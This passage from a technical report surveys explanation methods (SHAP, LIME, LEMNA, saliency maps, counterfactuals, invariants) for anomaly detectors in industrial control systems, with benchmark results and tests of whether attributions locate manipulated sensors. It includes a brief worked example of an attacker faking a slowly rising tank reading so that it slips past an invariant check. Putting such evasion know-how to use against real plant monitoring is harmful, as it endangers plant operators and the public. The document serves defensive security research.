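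*φ*(A) = ½ × (0.40 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.50

*φ*(B) = ½ × (0.20 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.30

The two shares add up to 0.80, the rise from 0.10 to 0.90. Shapley values always add up to the total change in this way, which is one of the main reasons for using them.

The scores do not show how the inputs interact. A alone adds 0.30 and B alone adds 0.10, which makes 0.40. The other 0.40 arises only when an unfamiliar laptop changes a pump setting, and SHAP splits it equally between A and B. An analyst who sees scores of 0.50 and 0.30 cannot tell that half of the rise comes from the combination, although the combination is probably the most suspicious thing about the command.

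A real model also needs a value for every input, so the software cannot leave one out. It usually replaces the missing input with values from a sample of background data and averages the results. The choice of background data affects the scores. If the sample came from a month in which contractors often changed pump settings from their own laptops, the starting score would probably be higher than 0.10, and A and B would share a smaller rise.

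The number of sets doubles with every input. A plant with 50 signals has 2⁵⁰ of them, more than a quadrillion, so computing the formula directly is impractical. Kernel SHAP tries only a sample of the sets. It then fits a linear model to the results, with weights from the Shapley formula, and uses the coefficients as scores. Tree SHAP uses the branches of decision trees to get the values with far less computation, and other versions exist for linear models and neural networks. Even these methods take computing time, which matters if the explanation has to appear with the alarm.

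SHAP must also be adapted for process data, because it explains a single output, while an anomaly detector of the kind described earlier predicts every sensor and actuator at once. Like earlier studies, Fung and colleagues explained only the prediction for the signal with the largest error. In the tank example, that signal would be the level sensor, and SHAP would score how much each value in the window of past states contributed to the sensor's prediction.

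### LIME and LEMNA

LIME replaces the model with a much simpler one that only has to be roughly right near the case in question. It works in five steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the input that caused the alarm.
2. Run each copy through the detector and record its score.
3. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted results.
5. Use the coefficients of the linear model as the scores of the inputs.

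In symbols, LIME chooses the coefficients *w* that minimise

Σ *π*(*z*) [ *f*(*z*) − (*w*₀ + Σ*ⱼ* *wⱼzⱼ*) ]²

over all copies *z*, where *f*(*z*) is the detector's score for a copy and *π*(*z*) is the copy's weight. In practice the software often limits how many inputs the linear model may use, so that the explanation stays short.

The laptop example shows how this differs from SHAP. Suppose the original command has a weight of 1, each copy missing one input has a weight of ½, and the copy missing both has a weight of ¼. The best linear fit then gives A a coefficient of about 0.57 and B about 0.37. These total roughly 0.93, more than the actual rise of 0.80, because a linear model can't reproduce the interaction between the laptop and the pump. Different weights would produce different scores. With many inputs, the software also picks the copies at random, so two runs on the same alarm may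 give different scores.

LIME's altered copies can also be unrealistic because LIME changes the inputs as if they were independent, which Bhusal and colleagues name as a limit on its practical use. This is a particular problem in a plant, where signals depend on one another. LIME might test a copy in which the pump is running, the inlet valve is open and the level is falling fast, a combination the physical process could never produce. The detector was not trained on any such state, so its output may be arbitrary, but that output still affects the explanation. SHAP can have the same problem when it mixes actual values with background values.

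LEMNA is a variant of LIME that its developers designed for security software. It changes the simple model in two ways. First, it fits a mixture of several linear models, because a single one may be a poor approximation if the detector's behaviour changes abruptly near the alarm. The explanation uses the coefficients of the component that best fits the case. Second, it adds a penalty, known as the fused lasso, on the differences between the coefficients of neighbouring inputs:

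Σ*ⱼ* | *wⱼ* − *wⱼ*₋₁ |

The penalty pushes neighbouring inputs towards similar scores. This is reasonable for successive readings from the same sensor, since ten consecutive readings usually matter together or not at all, but less so for unrelated sensors that happen to be in adjacent columns. The order in which an engineer listed the signals could therefore influence which of them receive high scores.

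### Saliency maps

A saliency map measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each input. For an anomaly detector, the output of interest is the prediction error *E*, and the score of input *j* is the slope

*sⱼ* = ∂*E* / ∂*xⱼ*

Software that trains neural networks already computes slopes of this kind, so producing a saliency map takes little extra work, but it requires access to the model's internals. Fung and colleagues assume the operator has this access, but a utility that has bought a sealed product often lacks it.

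Suppose the model for the tank predicts the next level by taking the last level and adding 0.01 m if the pump is on. At the first false reading, the level sensor's error was 0.16. If the last true reading had been 0.01 m higher, the error would have been 0.01 larger, so the slope for the level sensor is 1. The pump counts as 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, and its slope is only 0.01. The map therefore highlights the level sensor much more strongly than the pump.

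The pump's score is hard to interpret because a slope describes the effect of a slight change, and the pump can only be on or off. Slopes also depend on units. If the engineers had recorded the level in centimetres instead of metres, its slope would have been a hundredth as large, while the pump's would have stayed the same. Developers therefore usually put all inputs on a common scale first.

The map also scores the past readings used for the prediction, and when the first false reading arrives, all of these are still true. It points to the level sensor because that sensor's history drives the prediction. The false value of 0.60 m gets no score because it is not one of the inputs. The same applies to SHAP and LIME when they explain a prediction, which is one reason the timing of an attack can affect the result.

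Saliency maps can change a lot after a small change in the input, and several variants are designed to make them steadier. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting maps. Integrated gradients move in small steps from a baseline, such as a typical normal state, to the actual input and add up the slopes along the way. Expected gradients repeat this with many baselines from the training data, so the result depends less on any one of them.

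### Counterfactuals

The word "counterfactual" has two meanings in this literature. Fung and colleagues use it for a kind of attribution. Their additive version starts from a normal baseline, inserts one actual value at a time and measures how much the error grows. Their subtractive version starts from the actual case and takes one value away at a time. Applied to the alarm score in the laptop example, these methods give different results from SHAP and LIME:

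| Method | Score of A | Score of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one input to the baseline | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Remove one input from the actual case | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| LIME, with the weights above | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| SHAP | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

All four methods rank the laptop above the pump setting. But the laptop's score ranges from 0.30 to 0.70 for the same model and alarm, even though all the scores are calculated correctly. Adding an input shows its effect alone, and removing it shows how much the alarm score would drop without it. With two inputs, the SHAP value is the average of these two effects. An analyst who does not know which method produced a score can at most use it to rank the inputs.

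In the more common meaning, a counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to differ for the model to decide otherwise. The software searches for the smallest change to the input that reverses the decision. In the tank example, noise from the inflow meter accounted for 0.01 of the threshold of 0.05, so the level reading could differ from the prediction of 0.76 m by up to 0.04 m. The counterfactual is that the detector would not have raised an alarm if the level had read between 0.72 m and 0.80 m.

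A counterfactual explanation is easy to understand and needs no scores, but there is often more than one for the same alarm. If the threshold in the laptop example were 0.50, there would have been no alarm if the laptop had been familiar (a score of 0.20) or if the command had not changed the pump setting (0.40). The software has to show both or choose one, and the choice may influence what the analyst investigates. It should also exclude changes that the plant could not physically make. DeepAID, a method that Bhusal and colleagues tested, searches for the nearest case that the model would consider normal and presents the differences.

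Operators also can't rely on a counterfactual as an instruction, because it describes what would have prevented the alarm, which may have nothing to do with what would make the plant safe. An operator who recalibrated the level sensor to read 0.76 m again would stop the alarm while the tank kept filling.

### Rules and invariants

A decision tree learns rules from labelled examples. The software tries many questions about the data, such as whether a flow contains more than 100 packets, and keeps the one that best separates attacks from normal traffic. It then repeats this within each resulting group until the groups are nearly pure or the tree reaches a size limit. The answers on the path from the first question to the final decision form an if-then rule. The tree raises an alarm by applying this rule, so showing the rule to an operator is a faithful explanation of the decision.

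In their survey of digital twins, Sarker and colleagues describe other techniques that produce different kinds of rules. Association rules link events that tend to occur together, such as a certain user behaviour and a later breach. Fuzzy rules can classify traffic as slightly abnormal instead of forcing a yes or no. Belief rules attach a degree of confidence to a judgement, such as that an alarm is false. Classification rules identify the type of attack and can also select the response. This is an advantage over attributions, because a rule such as "if an unfamiliar laptop changes a pump setting, block the laptop" explains both the alarm and the action.

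Rules can also be post-hoc. The Industry 5.0 review describes a prototype in which Szczepanski and colleagues trained a neural network to detect attacks and then trained a decision tree to imitate its decisions. The neural network raises the alarm, and the analyst sees a path through the tree as the explanation. If the tree imitates the network correctly 95% of the time, one explanation in 20 is for a decision that the network did not make. The analyst cannot tell which one unless the software checks for a mismatch.

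An invariant is a rule that should hold during normal operation, and a violation raises an alarm. Engineers can write invariants from the design of the plant, but this takes a lot of expertise. Software can also mine them from records of normal operation. It generates candidate rules about sensors and actuators and discards those that the records contradict. Ideally, an engineer then reviews the rest. The records must cover varied operating conditions, because a rule that held all winter may fail in summer.

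For the tank, an invariant might be that the level rises by 0.005 to 0.02 m per time step while the pump is on. The first false reading breaks this rule because it falls by 0.15 m. The next reading also breaks it because it stays at 0.60 m when the level should be rising. The prediction model's error may shrink after a few steps, but the rule stays broken for as long as the reading is frozen.

An attacker who knew the rule could satisfy it by making the false reading rise by 0.005 m per step. Starting from 0.75 m, the reading would reach 0.80 m after ten steps, and the controller would stop the pump. The actual water level would then be 0.85 m, which is 0.15 m below the brim. The attacker would have avoided detection but failed to flood the plant, unless they could also falsify the pump status.

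This rule works because it applies only while the pump is on. A single limit for all conditions would have to allow for the falling level when the pump is off, so it would miss more anomalies. The hybrid detection review describes invariants with separate, tighter limits for each state of the plant, and others that cover network commands. Software can, for example, learn the usual order of read and write commands between two controllers and report a write command that arrives out of sequence.

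### One alert, eight explanations

The following table applies these forms to the alarm about the tank. The past incident and the monthly figure are invented.

| Type | What the operator would see | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| None | Anomaly score 0.17, threshold 0.05 | Where to look |
| Ranking by prediction error | Level sensor 0.16, inflow meter 0.01, pump 0.00 | Why the level should have been different |
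| Attribution (SHAP, LIME, LEMNA or saliency map) | Main contributor: recent level readings. Minor contributor: pump status | Whether the level was too high or too low |
| Counterfactual | No alarm if the level had read 0.72 to 0.80 m | Why that range is normal |
| Decision tree rule | Pump on and level down by more than 0.05 m in one step | Why this combination is a problem |
| Invariant | Level should rise by 0.005 to 0.02 m per step while the pump is on. It fell by 0.15 m | Whether the sensor, the pump or a leak is responsible |
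| Similar case | Closest match: 12 March, faulty level sensor, replaced | Whether the cause is the same this time |
| Text | Tank level reads 0.60 m but should be about 0.76 m with the pump running | How the software arrived at the expected value |
| Global explanation | Level readings were the main contributor to half of last month's alarms | Anything about this alarm |

The ranking by prediction error needs no explanation method, because the detector has already computed the errors. It is the obvious baseline, and a vendor that offers SHAP should be able to show that SHAP does better.

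The invariant and the text are probably the most useful explanations for the operator on shift. Both compare the reading with what the process should be doing, which the operator can check against their own knowledge of the plant. The attribution gives the right location but omits the direction of the error, which matters here because a reading that is too low keeps the pump running. The similar case is the only explanation that suggests what to do, but following it could be dangerous. If an attacker has imitated a sensor fault, the operator may order a new sensor and leave the pump on.

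None of the explanations distinguishes an attack from a broken sensor. To tell them apart, an analyst would need network data, such as a record of who had access to the controller. The operator may not need to know yet, because in either case the level reading is unreliable and the tank may be overfilling. The safe course is to check the water level directly and, if that takes too long, stop the pump.

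The text in the table can be produced without a language model. *Explainable hybrid intrusion detection for SCADA/ICS* proposes a pipeline that computes SHAP scores, keeps the largest few, looks up the plant's name for each input and adds the state of the process. Its sample output reads "Elevated Modbus write coil rate (+0.42 contribution) on PLC-05 during idle state". Modbus is a common industrial protocol, a coil is an on/off value in a controller, and PLC-05 is the controller. An engineer would understand that something is switching equipment on or off while the plant should be idle. An operator might need plainer wording, and either version is only as reliable as the SHAP scores it is based on.

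## Benchmark studies of detection performance and its trade-offs

The common worry that explainability leads to missed attacks applies mainly to interpretable models, which replace the detector. An interpretable model, such as a list of readable equations, may catch fewer attacks than a neural network would. A post-hoc explanation may arrive late or misrepresent what the model computed, but it does not directly change how many attacks are caught, because it leaves the detector's decisions unchanged.

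### Whether interpretable detectors catch fewer attacks

For process data, the most detailed comparison comes from Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, in *GeCos Replacing Experts*. Their detector, GeCo, learns one equation for each sensor and actuator from records of normal operation. For a tank in SWaT, a water treatment testbed, it learned

level(*t*) = 1.0 × level(*t* − 1) + 0.192 × inflow(*t* − 1) − 0.197 × outflow(*t* − 1) + 0.009

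A control engineer can check this without knowing any machine learning. The level stays the same unless water flows in or out, and the two flows have almost equal weights, as they should.

GeCo also addresses the gradual manipulation that can slip past a simple threshold. At each step it adds the latest prediction error to a running total and subtracts an allowance *δ* for ordinary noise:

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + | *x*(*t*) − *x̂*(*t*) | − *δ*)

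GeCo raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold based on its largest value in the training data. In one SWaT attack, a false level reading rose by 1 mm every second. Each step was a small error, but the errors accumulated and GeCo raised the alarm before the attack ended.

The researchers ran GeCo and five earlier detectors on four public datasets. SWaT, WADI and BATADAL cover water treatment and distribution, and HAI comes from an industrial testbed with simulated power generation. The table gives the share of attacks that four of the detectors caught, followed by the number of separate false alarms:

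| Dataset | GeCo (equations) | Invariant (mined rules) | SIMPLE (four heuristics) | Seq2SeqNN (neural network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, 36 attacks | 86%, 4 | 86%, 182 | 75%, 18 | 75%, 36 |
| WADI, 14 attacks | 79%, 0 | 43%, 2 | 64%, 8 | 64%, 7 |
| HAI, 50 attacks | 90%, 8 | 50%, 12 | 88%, 4 | 26%, 14 |
| BATADAL, 14 attacks | 100%, 0 | 100%, 865 | 71%, 4 | 14%, 1 |

GeCo caught more attacks than the neural network on every dataset and raised fewer false alarms. Invariant, like GeCo, uses rules that people can read, but it raised 865 false alarms on BATADAL, where GeCo raised none. The two readable detectors differ from each other about as much as either differs from the neural network, so a buyer can infer little about a model's performance from its interpretability.

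The exact size of the gap is uncertain because GeCo's developers ran the competing detectors themselves and tuned two of GeCo's settings separately for each dataset. Invariant detected 43% of the WADI attacks in their run but 100% in its original publication. The neural network also did better on SWaT in its original publication, where it detected 81% of attacks with 20 false alarms. A newer or better-tuned network might close the gap or reverse it. GeCo itself detected 79% of the WADI attacks, but it was in alarm for only about a third of the time that attacks were under way.

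The same researchers compared GeCo with rules written by people. They collected 63 published invariants for SWaT, then dropped 14 duplicates and 16 that caused too many false alarms. The remaining 33 caught 53% of the attacks with three false alarms, while GeCo caught 86% with four. Writing such rules by hand is also slow. Experts from Singapore's water agency spent months trying to derive a model of SWaT and failed.

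Sparse graph models also aim to be interpretable without sacrificing detection performance. KASTEL's *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, a project with Carnegie Mellon University, describes a model that learns relationships only between physically connected components. It has fewer parameters than earlier deep-learning detectors and lets an analyst attribute an alarm to particular components. The project reports detection performance comparable to state-of-the-art baselines, but its summary gives no detection rates and names no datasets, so the model could be slightly better or somewhat worse than those baselines. *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025) reports an improvement over existing methods on SWaT, WADI and HAI, using a graph of causes and effects that engineers can inspect.

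*Detect First, Explain Later* (2026) evaluates a detector that checks readings against constraints on how the process should behave. The detector did much worse on BATADAL than on HAI, and raised more false alarms there, because the constraints matched the BATADAL network less well. The engineering time needed to fit the constraints to each site may therefore be a bigger drawback of interpretable detectors than lower accuracy.

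GeCo automates that work, but training can take a long time. On a server with 128 processor threads, it took less than four minutes for BATADAL but almost 47 days for WADI, which has 122 signals. Retraining the model after every pump replacement would be impractical for a plant of that size, although engineers could shorten the search by indicating which signals are related.

Wolsing (2026) concludes in his RWTH Aachen University dissertation, *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research*, that the field favours complex detection methods with little justification and that lightweight ones can work well. He helped develop GeCo and SIMPLE, so he is partly assessing his own work. But nobody has shown that complex models are generally better on process data. Wolsing and colleagues cite a survey of the field in which the average publication tested its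 detector on 1.3 datasets and compared it with 0.5 other detectors.

### How long a post-hoc explanation takes

An exact Shapley calculation over 20 inputs must evaluate 1,048,576 (2²⁰) combinations of known and unknown inputs. Okpara (2026), in *Evidence-Based Governance for Trustworthy AI*, measured 0.05 milliseconds per prediction for one network detector. At that speed, explaining a single alarm would take 52 seconds, or almost an hour and a half if each combination were averaged over 100 background cases. With the 41 inputs of a common network dataset, it would take about three and a half years even without the averaging.

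With 2,000 sampled combinations and 100 background cases, Kernel SHAP would make 200,000 predictions. At the same speed, these would take about 10 seconds, or less if the software ran them in batches. An operator investigating a tank can wait that long, but explaining all 10,098 alarms in the earlier base-rate example would take 28 hours. A security team would therefore probably have to request explanations only for the alarms it had not already dismissed.

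Sampled scores are estimates. As with LIME, two runs on the same alarm may differ, and inputs with similar scores may swap places in the ranking. If the model reacts to a rare combination of inputs, a small sample may also miss most of the cases that reveal it. Using fewer background cases also saves time, but then a few records must represent normal traffic.

Studies of explainable detectors seldom report how long the explanations took. Okpara reports training and prediction times but not the time for SHAP. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Security Enhancement*, Ayan, Rashid and colleagues (2026) explained only 100 of about 25,000 test records to keep the calculation manageable, and they don't give a time either. *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* identifies counterfactual analysis as the main bottleneck in live operation. GeCo needs no separate explanation step, because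 each alarm belongs to a particular equation. It checks the whole state of a plant in 0.1 to 1.7 milliseconds.

### Recent explainable network detectors

Ayan and colleagues trained two neural networks on NSL-KDD, a cleaned-up version of a 1999 dataset. One was a convolutional network and the other an LSTM, which is designed for sequences. The dataset has 125,973 connection records, which the researchers sorted into normal traffic and four types of attack. Both networks reached 99% accuracy.

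However, overall accuracy barely reflects how well a model detects rare attacks. The convolutional network caught 33% of "user to root" attacks, in which somebody with an ordinary account gains full control of the machine, and the LSTM caught 23%. Only 52 of the records are of this type, so missing all of them would lower accuracy by just 0.04 percentage points. The paper's averages are also unreliable. It reports an average F1 score (which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real) of 0.93 for the LSTM across the five classes, but the LSTM's five separate scores average 0.82, below the convolutional network's 0.86.

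The SHAP results cover only denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with requests. Both networks reacted to high rates of connection errors, which makes sense for a flood. They already caught 99% of these attacks, so an analyst would have more use for an explanation of why they missed most of the user-to-root attacks. A random sample of 100 records would probably not contain any of those attacks.

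In a study by Ayan and colleagues, fifteen cybersecurity specialists worked through a case in the system's interface and then rated the system's reliability, its usability and their trust in it. The researchers left measuring reliance to future work.

Okpara tested a random forest and a gradient boosting model, both of which combine decision trees, on about 31,000 network flows with six features. Okpara describes the data as NSL-KDD, but the file name and features appear to match CICIDS2017, a later dataset of simulated office traffic. The only attacks were port scans, in which an intruder tries many ports to see which services respond. The paper reports 100% on every main metric, which cannot be exact because the random forest made 12 errors and the gradient boosting model made 18.

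SHAP showed that both models relied most on the average size of the packets sent. Port scans used packets of 40 to 60 bytes, while ordinary web traffic averaged 512 to 1,024. Packet size is a plausible reason for an alarm, and an analyst could check it, but Okpara's study did not include any analysts.

Haque, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI-Driven Cyber Risk Analytics and Model Reliability Assessment for Intelligent Governance*, used part of CICIDS2017 and reported 11 errors in 4,500 test records. The task was only to distinguish one kind of flooding attack from normal traffic. They describe four models in their methods but give detailed results for a fifth. They say they will present several SHAP charts but show none. They still conclude that SHAP makes the predictions understandable to analysts, although no analysts took part in the study.

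*L-XAIDS* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) combined decision trees with LIME and a tool that ranks inputs across the whole dataset, and reached 85% accuracy on the UNSW-NB15 dataset. The difference from 99% is not evidence that explanations reduce accuracy, because the datasets are different and LIME does not change the model's decisions.

Wolsing and colleagues showed GeCo's alerts to six engineers with experience of industrial systems and asked them to explain three real attacks and one false alarm from SWaT. The engineers misread only one of the 18 attack cases (three per engineer). Three of the six recognised the false alarm, and two others said they could find no attack. All six saw GeCo's explanations, so the study cannot show how well they would have done without them.

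### Why near-perfect scores say little about a plant

Even a detector with scores this high can raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Okpara's random forest wrongly flagged 0.13% of normal flows, and a third of the test flows were attacks, so almost every alarm was real. In the earlier example, with 100 malicious flows in a million, the same detector would raise about 1,300 false alarms and 100 real ones.

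The attacks are also old. NSL-KDD goes back to 1999, and Haque and colleagues acknowledge that CICIDS2017 may not represent newer ransomware or attacks through suppliers. Neither dataset includes data from a physical process, so a detector can score 100% on both without being tested on equipment such as pumps.

Datasets from water plants and other testbeds do contain a process, but their labels are imprecise. A label may mark an attack as over when the attacker stops falsifying a reading, even though the tank takes a while to return to normal. An alarm during that time is arguably correct, but the benchmark counts it as false. Wolsing and colleagues therefore counted an alarm as false only if it was at least 60 seconds away from an attack. This choice is reasonable, but a different margin would have changed the same detectors' false-alarm counts. Some of the attacks may also be impossible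 to detect from the data, in which case a perfect score would be suspicious.

Attacks are harder to detect in real plants than in simulators. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on recordings from a real facility that circulates liquid sodium. He inserted the same types of artificial attack into both and allowed each detector a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. On the simulator, classical statistical detectors caught every attack of moderate severity for six of the seven attack types, while neural networks caught 89% or more for only two. On the real plant, detection rates fell by varying amounts and were lowest for the neural networks. The detectors ranked similarly on both, so a benchmark may help a utility choose between products even if it cannot predict how many attacks the chosen one will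 catch.

The attacker in Blakely's study knows the plant's limits but does not probe the detector for weaknesses, as a more capable attacker might. The permitted false-alarm rate is also fairly high, equal to the rate that produced about 86 false alarms a day in the earlier example. Classical detectors are not always easy to interpret, but the results give plant operators little reason to accept an opaque neural network for better detection.

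In *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS*, Lenz, Raab and colleagues (2026) at RWTH Aachen report related problems in building a single detector for both network traffic and process data. Their first design required sorting continuous readings, such as temperatures, into a few categories. They compared several ways of doing this, and the best one depended on the performance metric. They could use benchmark data with labelled attacks to choose between them, but a plant would not have such data.

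They then tried a large language model as the detector, hoping to avoid manual settings. Monitoring all of SWaT at once needed more than the 96 GB of graphics memory they had. When they limited the model to one part of the plant at a time, it raised alarms almost constantly in every part except one, where the readings varied little. They could not see why the model raised an alarm, so it was hard to tell true alarms from false ones.

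Their third experiment concerned a detector that looks for unusual timing between network packets. In a simulated plant, the average gap between packets on one connection was about 46 milliseconds over both a cable and a poor wireless link, but the standard deviation rose from 0.37 milliseconds over the cable to 1.47 over the wireless link. The detector cannot distinguish this kind of interference from an attack. An explanation that pointed to irregular packet timing would be faithful to the model, but the analyst would still not know whether to look for an intruder or a faulty antenna.

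### How explanations can expose a shortcut

A detector can also score well by learning something about the dataset that has little to do with attacks. A port number, for example, indicates which service a network message is for. If the people who staged the attacks always used the same port, a model can score well by memorising that number. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (Hakim, Uddin and Anich, 2026) reports that researchers found the destination port alone was enough for high accuracy on one widely used benchmark. It also cites a study in which near-perfect detectors fell to chance level on other datasets.

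Hakim and colleagues tried to prevent this shortcut by replacing port numbers with four broad categories. They trained four small models on traffic from one industrial testbed and tested them on two other networks without retraining. The models scored high on the first network but not on the others. SHAP values for 200 connections showed that the models still relied overwhelmingly on the port categories. The most influential category was 96 times as common in the training network's attack traffic as in one test network's, and 435 times as common as in the other's. Grouping the ports did not remove the shortcut, because the categories still indicated where the traffic came from.

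One of the test datasets lacked some of the inputs, and the researchers filled them with zeros, which may explain part of the failure on that network. The proportion of attacks in the test data also changed which network looked harder for the models. One looked harder with equal numbers of attacks and normal connections, and the other looked harder with the natural proportions.

Explanations may also help to reveal detections that were correct only by chance. Most benchmarks count any alarm during an attack as a detection, whatever triggered it. If the explanation points to a part of the plant that the attack did not affect, the alarm may have been a coincidence. In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, Koistinen and Hellsten (2026) describe a detector they built that learns how sensors, controllers and network devices depend on one another and uses these links to explain its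 alarms. They argue that evaluations should take into account both explanations and gradual changes in how the plant behaves.

A model may depend too much on a single input even when that input is a real sign of an attack. In Okpara's study, packet size accounted for 82.7% of the gradient boosting model's feature importance, compared with 32.4% in the random forest. The two models had nearly the same accuracy, but Okpara points out that an attacker could try to evade the gradient boosting model by changing packet size.

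An explanation alone cannot establish that a model has learned a shortcut. Hakim and colleagues used SHAP to find that their models relied on ports, but they needed traffic from other networks to establish that this was a shortcut. An analyst who sees "destination port" at the top of a single alert might well find it a sensible reason and accept the alarm. The model's maintainers have a better chance of noticing the shortcut, because they can compare explanations for hundreds of alarms with normal traffic from their own plant before the detector goes live.

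## Tests of whether explanations find the real cause

Analysts usually cannot prove a plausible explanation for an alarm right or wrong, because nobody knows for certain which inputs should have mattered. Control systems are an exception because researchers who stage an attack on a test plant know which sensor or actuator they manipulated. They can then check whether an attribution ranks that component first.

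A test of whether an explanation finds the real cause does not measure faithfulness, which is how well the explanation reflects what the model computed. Suppose an attacker falsifies a tank's level reading, which makes the controller run the pump for too long, and the detector reacts only to the pump. An attribution that names the pump is faithful but sends the operator to the wrong component. An operator who has to find the fault needs the correct location more than a faithful explanation.

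### The 2024 test on 156 manipulations

Early tests of this kind were small, but their results were encouraging. In one study, researchers examined the few signals with the largest prediction errors and traced eight of ten attacks on SWaT, the water treatment testbed. Another study reported success on both attacks tested. Fung and colleagues suspected that such results would not generalize, and in 2024 they published a much larger test.

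The researchers used 156 manipulations, each of a single sensor or actuator. Of these, 43 came from SWaT and 24 from WADI, a water distribution testbed. The operators of the two testbeds had carried out 47 attacks, and when an attack changed several components, the researchers counted each one separately. The other 89 manipulations came from a simulated chemical plant. For each one, the researchers ran the plant for 40 simulated hours and shifted one component by two to five standard deviations. This let them vary the size and location of the manipulations systematically, though the manipulations did not imitate any particular attacker's plan.

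Five detectors monitored the data. Three were neural networks (a convolutional network, a GRU and an LSTM) that predicted the plant's next state from the previous 50 states. The other two, a linear model and PASAD, were statistical methods that modelled each signal separately. PASAD measures how far a signal has departed from its usual pattern.

The researchers adapted eight attribution methods, including SHAP, LIME, LEMNA and saliency maps, and first screened them on artificial cases in which a change to one input was the only source of error. SHAP, LEMNA and saliency maps did best and nearly always beat a simple ranking of the signals by prediction error, so the researchers tested these three on the attacks.

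To score the results they defined a measure called AvgRank. For each manipulation *a*, the software sorts all inputs by their scores and notes the place *r* of the manipulated one. It then divides this place by the number of inputs *n* in that plant, and averages over all *N* manipulations:

AvgRank = (1/*N*) Σ*ₐ* *rₐ* / *nₐ*

Lower scores are better. At a score of 0.187 in a plant with 50 inputs, an operator who checked the components in the order listed would reach the manipulated one at about the ninth attempt (0.187 × 50 = 9.35). A random order would score about 0.5, or about the 25th attempt. Near misses earn some credit, which seems reasonable because the seven operators surveyed generally preferred a longer list to one or two suspects.

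### Results at the moment of the alarm

The researchers began with the simplest explanation, the ranking by prediction error at the moment when the detector raised the alarm:

| Detector | Manipulations detected | Manipulated input ranked first | In top five | In top ten | AvgRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% | 0.304 |
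| Convolutional network | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% | 0.171 |

Even with the detector that did best on this measure, the top-ranked input was correct in only 39% of cases. The two statistical methods caught the most manipulations but were the worst at locating them. Fung and colleagues think this is because a method that models each signal separately cannot account for how components affect each other, so it is especially likely to flag components that merely responded to the attack.

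The results vary widely around the averages. With the convolutional network, the manipulated input was among the top five more than half the time, but in about a third of cases it was not in the top ten. An operator would often find the fault quickly but sometimes lose a lot of time, and could not tell from the list which case it was.

The attribution methods did worse. This table gives their AvgRank at the same moment:

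| Detector | Error ranking | SHAP | LEMNA | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.187 | 0.224 | 0.246 | 0.257 |
| GRU | 0.141 | 0.193 | 0.242 | 0.221 |
| LSTM | 0.171 | 0.214 | 0.236 | 0.248 |

All three methods did worse than the error ranking on all three networks. With the convolutional network and 50 inputs, LEMNA would rank the manipulated component about 12th instead of ninth.

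The test covers only real manipulations that the detector caught. It leaves out false alarms, which have no manipulated component and so no right answer to score. The software still produces a ranked list for each false alarm. Most alarms in practice are false, so operators would mostly see lists that the test doesn't evaluate.

### How timing affects the result

Fung and colleagues looked at when the alarms went off to find out why methods that did well in the screening did badly on attacks. Their example is an attack on AIT504, a chemical sensor in the reverse-osmosis stage of SWaT. The attacker set its reading to 16, which made the plant shut down a reverse-osmosis sequence. The error in the GRU's prediction for AIT504 was too small to set off the alarm. The total error crossed the threshold only when other parts of the plant reacted, more than 100 seconds after the attack began.

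If the software computes the attribution right at the start of the attack, the 50 past states that the model uses all predate the attack, so they don't include the false reading from AIT504. If it waits for the alarm, all 50 states come from the attack, but by then many signals besides AIT504 have also drifted from their expected values. The best window begins when the attack begins, because it contains the false reading throughout and less of the aftermath. In real time, though, nobody knows when the attack began.

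Few alarms came at a good moment. Of the 103 manipulations that the convolutional network detected, it caught 52 within the first 50 time steps and 41 after step 100, with only 10 in between. The AvgRank for these groups was:

| Time of alarm | Manipulations | Error ranking | SHAP | LEMNA | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0 to 49 | 52 | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.388 | 0.304 |
| Steps 50 to 99 | 10 | 0.228 | 0.113 | 0.122 | 0.145 |
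| Step 100 or later | 41 | 0.095 | 0.182 | 0.096 | 0.225 |

The earliest alarms leave the operator the most time to act but have the worst explanations. For these alarms, LEMNA would rank the manipulated component about 19th out of 50. Late alarms are less of a problem than the AIT504 case suggests, because LEMNA and the error ranking did well on them, although SHAP and saliency maps did worse. The comparison is rough because each row contains different attacks and the middle row has only ten.

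The researchers then repeated the test, assuming they knew when each manipulation began. LEMNA improved from 0.246 to 0.112 on the convolutional network, from 0.242 to 0.083 on the GRU and from 0.236 to 0.107 on the LSTM. In a plant with 50 inputs, the improvement on the convolutional network is equivalent to moving from 12th place to about sixth.

Fung and colleagues conclude that attribution methods beat the error ranking when the window starts with the anomaly. Their results clearly support this only for LEMNA. SHAP scored 0.167 on the convolutional network, against 0.164 for the error ranking, and was only slightly ahead on the other two models. Saliency maps did not beat the error ranking on any model.

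The researchers suggest using attributions in later investigations, with the plant's archive of process data, because the start of an attack is easier to establish afterwards. An engineer could try several starting points and compare the resulting lists. This could help even with attacks that the detector missed, although someone would need another reason to suspect them. On the convolutional network, LEMNA scored 0.106 for missed manipulations, about the same as for detected ones, while the error ranking scored 0.334, much worse than for detected ones.

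### Which manipulations are hardest to trace

Attribution also depends on the kind of component. These are the AvgRank values for the convolutional network, again with a known start:

| Method | Sensors | Actuators with a continuous range | On-off actuators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error ranking | 0.162 | 0.306 | 0.330 |
| SHAP | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.275 |
| LEMNA | 0.085 | 0.034 | 0.291 |

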